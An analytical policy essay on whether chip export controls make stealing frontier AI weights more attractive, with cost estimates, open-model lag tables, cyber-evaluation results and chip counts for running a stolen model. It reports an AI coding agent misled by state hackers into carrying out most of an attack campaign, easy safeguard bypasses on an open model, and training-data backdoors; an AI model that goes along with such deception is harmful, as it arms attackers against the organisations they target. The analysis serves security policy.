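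*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes an earlier, more cautious version of this claim from Nevo and colleagues, who wrote that weights could in some cases, though not all, let a thief use the full model at "a tiny fraction" of the training cost.

Ord objects that inference would be the "lion's share" of the thief's costs at the scale on which people use the leading models. The two claims concern different amounts of use, and RAND's figures for GPT-4 show roughly where each is right. Suppose one copy of the model works as an agent day and night, producing 50 tokens a second. In a year it produces about 1.6 billion tokens, which cost about $7,900 at half a cent per thousand.

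| Copies running all year | Cost of inference | Compared with GPT-4's $78 million training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.8 million | 1% |
| 1,000 | $8 million | 10% |
| 10,000 | $79 million | about equal |
| 1 million | $7.9 billion | 100 times as much |

Nevo is right about a team of hackers or weapons designers with a few hundred copies, while Ord is right about a national service or an economy with a million AI workers. At several thousand copies, the thief's inference bill is substantial but still less than the cost of training. For the largest newer models, inference would cost as much as training at about 100,000 copies instead of 10,000, so Nevo would be right over a wider range.

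These are prices for a buyer who can get good chips. A thief under export controls would pay more, or might not find enough chips at any price. But the same shortage would make training a model harder than running a stolen one, unless the thief wanted to run it on a very large scale.

At least one Chinese developer has struggled to serve its own model at that scale. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that demand overwhelmed Zhipu AI's servers after it released GLM 4.7, and that the company had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier number. Zhipu already had the weights it wanted to serve. A stolen model might have attracted even more customers, but Zhipu would have had to run it on the same servers.

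Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo answered that this matters for economic competition between countries, but that even there a theft might give the attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". That comparison expresses the replacement effect, but "years" now looks too long for China. Lohn (2026) estimated in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones.

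Nevo worried most about someone using a stolen model "to do something terrible". Such an attacker needs few chips, and the model is just as useful for that purpose if its owner has a better one a few months later. But chip controls don't make the weights more valuable to a terrorist group, because it would lack the money and staff to train a frontier model even if it were free to buy chips. The danger Nevo described is a good reason to guard the weights with or without chip controls.

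The replacement effect requires a thief that has the money and skill to train a frontier model but lacks the chips. Few states fit that description. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems, and concludes that small and middle powers cannot train models at the leaders' pace. China is the obvious candidate for a state that export controls could push from training its own models to stealing them.

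### Who says that controls encourage theft?

Many writers accept parts of this argument, but apparently no prominent writer says outright that tighter chip controls increase the incentive to steal weights. Sastry and colleagues come closest. They call cutting off compute a blunt instrument and warn that, over time, it "could further incentivize other attempts to get around a limit", such as smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud or building a separate supply chain. The same reasoning applies to stealing weights, which would be another way around the limit.

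The House Select Committee on the CCP attributes China's weaker chips and lagging models to its weak chipmaking equipment, and describes how Chinese actors obtain tools, chips and models by lawful and illicit means. It complains that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from making full use of China's dependence. It treats illicit acquisition as a reason for tighter controls and does not ask whether tighter controls would cause more of it. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* mentions a report whose title comes closer to the argument: "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". If China steals what it cannot buy, then forbidding more sales should lead to more theft.

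Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, says that China's motives for theft were limited until recently and grew for reasons that have little to do with chips. One is the tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Another is secrecy. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it". AI companies had also accumulated thousands of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which made them attractive targets even apart from their models.

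Lohn's point about Mythos follows the same logic as the argument about chips, except that the scarce resource is access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 tests, Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, failed to run an attacker's code on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models succeeded on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, as a thief would. For a state that wants this capability, free open-weight models are therefore a poor alternative to theft. Chip controls make stealing such a model more valuable only if the state could have trained one itself without the controls.

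Lohn also doubts that Beijing treats the shortage of chips as an emergency. He testified in April 2026 that China had bought none of the chips that Washington cleared for sale in late 2025, apparently because it preferred to build up its own industry even if that meant shortages. He calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed", since its government also distrusts foreign models and its companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough. Those companies do seem to feel the shortage, though. They have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and American developers accuse them of training on the outputs of American models.

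### From a higher payoff to more attempts

Even if controls do raise the gain from theft, more attempts need not follow. A rational thief tries if

chance of success × gain from theft > cost of trying

where the cost includes the consequences of discovery. Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives the smallest gain that makes an attempt worthwhile. The controls change the decision only if they move the gain from one side of that figure to the other.

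In the worked example with an open model of quality 0.5, controls raised the gain from 0 to 10 for the intelligence service with one narrow job, and lowered it from 40 to 15 for the country that could use every chip. If a theft is worth attempting at any gain above 5, the intelligence service would try only with the controls in place, while the country would try with or without them. If the gain has to exceed 20, the intelligence service would not try in either case, and the controls would deter the country.

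Even a fairly low gain is probably enough to make an attempt worthwhile for a state. Chinese hackers were stealing from American technology companies long before the 2022 chip controls. Lohn cites Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from several of the largest in 2009. Nevo points out that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report any software vulnerabilities they find to the government, which passes them on to its hackers. The state can therefore get ways into other people's systems with little effort.

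Intelligence services also carry out very large operations for less definite rewards. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group thought to be sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations. It then broke into more than 200 of them, controlling each intrusion by hand, and went undetected for about 14 months. Even without chip controls, a service willing to do that would probably be interested in a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

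Banerjee, however, suggests in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a theft could make later ones harder, because AI companies would respond with much heavier security. A thief who expects only one good opportunity might wait for a more valuable model. Better security also makes an attempt less likely to succeed, so the thief needs a larger potential gain to justify it. As security improves over time, export controls therefore have more effect on whether states attempt a theft. While AI companies are easy targets, a state will try to steal from them whether or not it is short of chips. If they become very hard targets, a shortage of chips could determine whether it tries.

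A state that has already decided to steal can also put more effort into it if the weights are worth more. Even a large intelligence service has a limited number of excellent hackers and undisclosed vulnerabilities, and each use of a vulnerability risks exposing it. If weights become more valuable than other secrets, the service may assign better people to them and accept a greater risk of discovery. This is probably the most likely way for chip controls to increase theft, but it requires the controls to make stolen weights more valuable. They may well make the weights less valuable to a state that wants to use AI throughout its economy.

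There are too few known cases to settle the matter. RAND's study counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently. It cited the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and neither is known to have been the work of a state short of chips. Comparing the periods before and after the controls is also difficult, because frontier models became much more attractive to steal at almost the same time as chips became harder to buy. The first chip controls came in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

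## The view that the use and the alternatives matter more than chips

The value of stolen weights may depend less on the thief's chip supply, which both views so far treat as the main influence, than on the intended use and the available alternatives. Some valuable jobs need so little compute that a state under strict controls can do them about as easily as one with plenty of chips, so the weights are worth stealing either way. But if the thief can download a model that does the same job nearly as well, stolen weights are worth little, however many chips the thief has.

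### Valuable jobs that need few chips

The tactical advantage that Lohn described in April 2026 lies mainly in cyber operations. His two examples were the company XBow and Anthropic's Mythos. XBow had topped the leaderboard of a bug bounty scheme, which pays people to report software flaws, by finding more than any human. Mythos had found so many flaws that Anthropic was overwhelmed and had not released the full list.

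An example of a small but valuable job came three months later. HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US government standard, and experts had already reviewed it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours, effectively halving its key strength. Cryptographers count key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes an attack vastly easier. The work cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. No working system used HAWK, so the attack endangered nobody's data. But a state that found such a weakness could keep it secret while its rivals adopted the flawed method.

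Attacks on ordinary computer networks are far cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how well public models could attack a simulated company network. One full attempt cost about £65. No model finished the attack, but the best one got through more than half of it, completing nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers later tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar cost of about $85 for one run by Claude Opus 4.6 against a simulated network that would take a human expert some 20 hours to get through.

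A strong model can also quickly write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote eight exploits in a test on flaws in an operating system's core, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

These budgets buy very little compute compared with a country's chip supply. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for an advanced chip, the HAWK budget would buy 40,000 chip-hours, or about 670 chips for 60 hours. If controls had taken away 99% of the 4.6 million AI chips in CSIS's estimate for China, the remaining 46,000 could still have run nearly 70 projects of that size at once. Even if controls made compute ten times as expensive, the HAWK attack would cost $1 million, which a large intelligence service could easily afford.

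One reason Lohn gave for China to steal Mythos was to find out what the secret model can do, which takes even less compute. At AISI's prices, ten attempts on its simulated network would cost $850. A thief could run a few hundred such tests in days and learn which of its own defences were no longer good enough, which would be valuable even if it never used the model for anything else.

However, stolen weights and a few hundred chips don't make anyone a skilled attacker. In an assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations in the near term. Mythos has weakened the point about expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked the model to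 find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But an attacker also has to choose targets, avoid detection and make sense of what it steals.

Many attackers don't need such a good model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic failings, such as default passwords and outdated systems, still account for most successful intrusions. Stolen weights are most useful against well-defended targets, where the attacker needs a flaw that has no fix yet.

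### Jobs that need many chips

Watching a whole population takes far more compute. Suppose a government fed a stolen model 10,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of that Chinese model as $2 per million input tokens. At that price, the government would spend $20 million a day on input alone, or about $7 billion a year, and would go through the equivalent of the HAWK budget every seven minutes.

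The government could avoid most of the expense by having a small, cheap model read every message and pass one in a hundred to the stolen model. That would cut the cost of running the stolen model to about $70 million a year. But then nearly all of the surveillance would run on a model that the government had not needed to steal. Chip controls limit this use of stolen weights, though much less than they would if the stolen model had to read every message.

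A public chatbot or a national workforce of AI agents is harder to run this way, because customers pay for the model's quality. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Ord's argument about inference costs holds for a Chinese company with stolen weights, because it would have to compete with every other Chinese developer for a share of that 10%.

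### A free model that is nearly as good

A closed model's weights are worth less to a thief when the model's lead over the best open one is smaller, as the diffusion rule's exemption implied.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before the measurement, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

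Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a single open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai with American ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on those with private questions. Some developers may train on test questions they find online, deliberately or not, which could explain the difference. The most recent figure for cyber skills alone comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

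| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Average of the best | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Several | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 |
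| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

For most work, a model three to six months behind the best models is a good substitute. A thief who wanted to draft reports, translate documents or write ordinary software would gain little from the newest weights.

Some thieves could also rent the model they want. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations. The group convinced the model that the work was defensive security testing, and the model then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers needed neither the weights nor advanced chips, since Anthropic's service did the computing. But Anthropic detected the campaign, whereas stolen weights would have let the group work unobserved,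 which is an advantage even if the model is no better.

Chips do affect the alternatives indirectly. The best free models come from Chinese companies, which train them under the export controls. If a tighter chip supply slowed these companies, the free models would fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more to everyone. The same would happen if the companies stopped publishing their weights. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders, so without the Chinese releases the lag might have been nearly twice as long. A thief in China could perhaps still use the unpublished Chinese models, but a thief elsewhere could not.

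### When the alternative cannot do the job

A model can be only a few months behind overall and still be far weaker at one skill. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the leading closed models when its weights came out. But in the July 2026 tests, it failed to run an attacker's code (arbitrary code execution) on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) based the tasks on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3's overall score of 32% came from earlier steps, such as making the software crash.

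A thief who needed to take over a browser in July would therefore have gained almost the full value of the job by stealing one of those closed models. Running Kimi K3 on more chips would not have made it a substitute, unless it eventually succeeded after many more attempts.

In the same assessment, the free model was of some use in an attack on AISI's simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. If an attempt costs less than $100, a thief can make up for a weaker model by trying more often. At $85 per attempt, a success would cost $850 with a model that succeeds one time in ten and about $130 with one that succeeds two times in three. In a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulation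 had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably overstated how well the weaker model could substitute for a stronger one.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. A model trained on a rival's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and American providers try to block requests for exploits. If this explanation is right, distillation is a poor alternative to theft for the skills that an intelligence service wants most. But the assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on this one benchmark.

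The gap also narrowed within weeks. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Its predecessor had scored 24% on the same exploit benchmark in the institutes' tests. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the new model scored 54.4% by Z.ai's own figures, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them, Z.ai put its model slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 83.8%. A rise from 24% to 54% on the exploit benchmark in two months is significant, even though Z.ai and the institutes may have run it differently.

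Other testers have since found that GLM-5.3 can do serious damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. A hostile intelligence service could do the same today without stealing anything.

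That job is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. GLM-5.3 is still far from reliable on long attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Stolen weights would still help a thief with the hardest attacks, though less than they would have in July.

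### How fast stolen weights lose value

A stolen model gives the thief less of an advantage as free models improve, even though it works as well a year later as it did on the day of the theft.

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the lead matters. Let L be the stolen model's lead over the best free model, in months, and suppose that the free models catch up steadily. Let v be what the thief gains in a month of use from each month of lead. The gain then starts at v × L per month and falls in a straight line to zero over L months, which gives

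total gain = ½ × v × L²

If v is 1, a three-month lead is worth 4.5 in total and a six-month lead is worth 18. Doubling the lead quadruples the gain because the thief has a bigger advantage and keeps it for longer.

Delay greatly reduces the total for the same reason. If the thief spends a month moving the file and getting the model to run, the three-month lead shrinks to two months and the total falls by more than half, from 4.5 to 2. With a six-month lead, the total falls by about 30% after the same delay.

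The thief's chip supply affects only v. For a use that needs many chips, halving the supply halves v and therefore the gain, but for a small job v barely changes. Halving the lead cuts the gain to a quarter in both cases. This is probably the strongest reason to think alternatives matter more than chips, although this comparison leaves out any effect chips have on the lead.

Real progress is less steady than the formula assumes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and that earlier models could rarely do some of what it did. When a skill arrives in a jump, the thief keeps the whole gain until a free model makes the same jump, then loses most of it at once. Doubling the lead would then only double the thief's total benefit.

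Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have had about four months before a free model could do the same kind of work, though perhaps not as well. Barry's estimate implies a longer lead, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release would be January or February, when Mythos Preview was not yet public.

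Defenders can also make the lead worth less. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs. A thief with the same model would have found many of the same flaws, and each fix left the thief one fewer to use. But repairs take time. Lohn notes that some systems are hard to shut down or restart, and that patches occasionally crash computers.

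What a thief produces with a stolen model can stay useful after better models appear. An intelligence service that used stolen weights to find a hundred unknown software flaws would still have some of them a year later, and could have used others to install backdoors. It would lose a flaw whenever someone else found and fixed it, which happens sooner as more people get capable models. For such a thief, a few months with the best model may be enough if it uses the model intensively. Intensive use requires more chips than occasional use, but still very few by national standards.

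The newest closed models stay attractive because each generation can do something valuable that the last could not. Interconnects describes open models as always catching up for this reason, even though they quickly make older abilities cheap. To stay ahead, a thief would have to steal again every few months and would face the heavier security that Banerjee expects after a first theft.

### Why an unreleased model is the best target

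The lags in the table start on the day of a closed model's public release. Developers finish their models before then, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for three months and free models match it three months after its release. A thief who takes the weights as soon as training ends has a lead of six months instead of three. By the formula above, the theft is worth four times as much.

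Keeping a model secret also removes the other alternatives to stealing it. Outsiders can't rent an unreleased model under a false name or train another model on its answers. Other developers may not know what it can do, so they have less idea what to aim for. Mythos was unreleased when Lohn testified, though Anthropic had given its partners access. Three months later, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about the HAWK attack, still described it as unreleased. A government without access would not have learned that such an attack was possible until Anthropic chose to publish it.

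Banerjee also picked an unreleased model as the most valuable target, though for its use in AI research. For cyber operations, the argument is that a few hundred chips are enough and that, for some months, the thief can't get another model that does the work as well.

The thief would also have to trust the model. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and thinks that Beijing is well aware of the danger. Many outsiders will have looked for odd behaviour in a released model, but a thief with an unreleased one would have to look alone and might miss something. Trust matters less for exploits than for most other work, since the thief can test an exploit on its own machines. It would be much harder to check a stolen model's opinion on whether one of a billion citizens was disloyal.

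## How many chips it takes to run a stolen frontier model

A thief needs enough chips to hold a whole frontier model before getting a single answer, whereas a paying customer can ask one question for a few cents because the provider spreads the cost of its machines over many users. Beyond the minimum needed to hold the model, the number of chips depends on how much work the thief gives it, how quickly the answers must come, and how good the serving software is.

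The leading American companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, but Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a reasonable stand-in. Moonshot's data sheet, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, the best open model in Raschka's December comparison, takes up the same amount of space. Some closed models may be larger.

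### From the file to an answer

An AI chip works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory. One chip can't hold a model of this size, so the operator splits the weights among many chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. Loading the weights is quick. Hyperstack, a cloud company, had K3 answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software on 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

The chips then process the prompt, a step called prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, they can process its words in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy.

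The model generates its answer one token at a time, a process called decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips have to fetch weights from memory again for every token. K3 reduces this work by dividing most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and using only 16 of them for each token, so it uses 104 billion weights per token. The other 2.7 trillion must also stay in memory, since the next token may need different experts.

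The chips also store intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation instead of recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, usually grows with every token the model reads or writes.

A server can generate answers for many conversations at once. It fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for every conversation that needs it, so a busy server uses much less chip time per token than a quiet one. A small group of thieves will have too few conversations to get this benefit, and its chips will be idle much of the time.

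### Why generation depends on memory

Each active weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations for each token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the chips must also fetch 52 gigabytes. For a single conversation, the time each part takes is roughly:

arithmetic time = 208 billion operations ÷ operations per second

memory time = 52 gigabytes ÷ memory bandwidth

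Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The table compares the H100 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export controls of the time. The times assume that one chip does all the work. Splitting the model among several chips shortens both times by the same factor.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |
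| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Arithmetic time per token | 0.2 milliseconds | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Memory time per token | 15 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

When generating tokens, both chips spend far longer reading memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 is slightly faster than the H100 even though it does arithmetic nearly seven times more slowly. In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala puts the H20's advantage at 20% more tokens per second when few conversations share the chip. Somala also reports that chips typically reach only about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed while generating, compared with 30 to 50% in training. Training depends on arithmetic speed, so a training run would take nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s.

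The H20 loses this advantage on a busy server. With a few hundred conversations at once, nearly every expert is in use, so the chips fetch all 1.4 terabytes of weights once per step but do separate arithmetic for each conversation. On the same rough figures, arithmetic starts to take longer than fetching the weights at about 250 conversations on H20s and about 2,000 on H100s.

The H20's weakness also shows when it runs agents, because they read much more than they write. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes tests on recorded sessions of a coding agent. In the median turn, the model took in 142,000 tokens and wrote 444. Most of the input was the earlier part of the session, so a server with enough memory could have reused stored results for about 95% of the input, leaving 7,100 new tokens to read. By the calculation above, an H100 would take 1.5 seconds to read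 them and 6.8 seconds to write the answer, while an H20 would take 10 seconds and 5.8 seconds. The H20 would take nearly twice as long overall, and would fall further behind if many agents shared the machine.

Somala is right that the H20 is a good chip for long answers to short questions, but the case for using it is weaker for agents. Somala accepts that a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which shrinks the stored conversation by over 90%, makes shorter tasks depend more on arithmetic speed, which favours newer chips. K3 uses the same technique in about a quarter of its layers.

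### The smallest installation

At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes at least 10 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits, they fill 2.8 terabytes and take at least 20. Hyperstack measured the K3 download at 1,561 gigabytes, which is larger than the 4-bit figure because Moonshot kept the attention layers and a few other parts at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis notes. Twelve H200s could just hold the download.

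| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips that hold the weights | Chips in a practical set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 17 | 24 (estimate) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The last column is higher because the chips usually come in servers of eight and need spare memory for conversations. The figures for Nvidia's newer chips, the B200 and B300, come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The H200 figure comes from a user's account, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, in which each chip held about 103 gigabytes of weights and had 38 gigabytes left for everything else. Nvidia's own recipe, *Kimi K3*, specifies 32 H200s. In its release announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the developer Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for efficient service.

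A thief who finds the weights stored at 8 or 16 bits can round them to 4 and run the model on fewer chips. Two earlier Moonshot models have a trillion weights each, one stored at 8 bits and the other at 4. The 8-bit model needed 16 of Nvidia's H800s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, while vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H20s as enough for the 4-bit model. But Moonshot had trained the 4-bit model to work with rounded weights, as it did with K3. Rounding a model without this training can make its answers worse.

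The chips also need memory for each conversation. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by the makers of the serving program SGLang, K3 stores about 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed block of about 54 megabytes on each of eight chips. The per-token data for an agent session of 142,000 tokens therefore takes nearly 4 gigabytes. The usual way of splitting the model puts a full copy of this data on every chip, which raises the total to about 31 gigabytes across an eight-chip server.

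LMSYS found that output collapsed when this memory ran out. With the usual split, eight GB300s (B300-class chips in a larger linked system) had room for 1.5 million tokens, and the collapse came at 16 simultaneous agents. Spreading a single copy of the store across the chips made room for 12.2 million tokens, and the same chips then served 48 agents. SemiAnalysis saw a similar collapse on a server of eight B300s once more than eight agents used it. The share of earlier work the server could reuse fell from 95% to less than 10%, so it had to read at least 18 times as many tokens afresh. A thief who is short of memory therefore needs more computing power too.

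### How reasoning and agents multiply the work

A short question and answer might use 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Moonshot's prices of $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that costs 1.8 cents. If K3 first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to about 17 cents, more than nine times as much. K3 always reasons before it answers, though users can choose how much.

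Agents multiply the work further. SemiAnalysis's median session had 65 turns, and multiplying the medians gives roughly 9.2 million input tokens and 29,000 output tokens per session. Moonshot charges a tenth of its normal price for input already in memory. With 95% of the input in memory, the session costs about $4.45, nearly 250 times as much as the short answer. About 43 cents of that is for output, and the rest is for input.

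These are prices for customers, but they roughly reflect the chip time each kind of work takes. A thief with enough chips to give analysts a chatbot may have far too few to give each of them an agent. The multiplication is also why Ord expected inference to dominate the cost of AI.

### Chips for a team, an agency and a country

The number of chips that a group of agents needs is roughly:

chips = agents × tokens per turn ÷ (seconds per turn × tokens per second per chip)

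The estimates below assume that every agent works around the clock, takes a turn each minute, and processes 142,444 tokens per turn, most of them from memory. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that each GB300 chip processes 8,047 tokens a second and each B200 processes 3,976, counting input and output together, when each user receives 50 tokens a second.

A small cyber team with 20 agents would need about six GB300s, so the minimum set-up of eight would be enough. It might need two or three eight-chip servers if its software handled memory as poorly as the software SemiAnalysis tested on B300s. An agency with 5,000 agents would need about 1,500 GB300s or 3,000 B200s. At LMSYS's ratio of 48 agents to eight chips, the same agency would need only about 830 GB300s, but LMSYS's agents received their answers more slowly.

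Suppose a national chat service has 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day, each exchange uses 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per GB300 in its most efficient set-up. If the service matched that, it would need about 44,000 chips to handle the busiest hour. Adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning to each answer would triple the tokens and require at least 130,000 chips, probably more, since writing a token takes more chip time than reading one.

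Poor software could make these chip counts far higher. Lambda, another cloud company, tested K3 in a plain set-up on 16 B200s and got about 93 tokens a second per chip, a twenty-eighth of LMSYS's figure. Software explains only part of that gap, because Lambda also used a slower chip and sent only 32 requests at a time.

Consumer agents would take the most chips. DeepSeek's agent service processes 92 trillion tokens a day for 1.54 million daily users, according to a November headline from the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). That is about 60 million tokens per person a day, or six or seven of the coding sessions above. Serving the same traffic with K3 would take about 260,000 GB300s, at SemiAnalysis's speed and with the same allowance for busy hours.

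A thief under export controls would probably have older or weaker chips, so the last column of the table assumes each chip does a tenth of the work of a GB300.

| Use | Assumed work | GB300s | Chips a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cyber team | 20 agents | 8 | 60 |
| Agency | 5,000 agents | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| National chat service | 100 million users, short answers | 44,000 | 440,000 |
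| National chat service | The same users, with reasoning | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| Consumer agent service | 1.54 million users | 260,000 | 2.6 million |

A tenth is a guess, and the right figure depends heavily on how fast each agent runs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* compares the chips at 107 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, the GB300 did 169 times as much work per chip as the H200, which managed only 70 tokens a second in total. The GB300 figure there is higher than the one used above, probably because SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as the software improves. The H200's memory and arithmetic are only a few times slower than the GB300's, so most of the gap must come from the high speed required and the faster links between GB300s. A thief with H200s would get more work from them by running more agents on the same chips, each at a lower speed.

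A team that runs agents overnight to find software flaws can tolerate slow output, but customers of a public service might leave for a faster rival.

### What Chinese chips can do

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Somala writes that DeepSeek got 60% of an H100's inference performance out of the Ascend 910C after adapting its software to the chip. By 2026, the H100 was well behind Nvidia's best chips.

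Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the company served DeepSeek's models on a machine that joins 384 Ascend 910 chips through a fast network. Separate groups of chips process prompts, generate answers and store conversations. The model's experts are spread over many chips, which suits generation because each chip has fewer weights to fetch. A model as large as K3 could fit on a small part of such a machine. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the service through which Huawei's cloud business sells access to models running on the same hardware.

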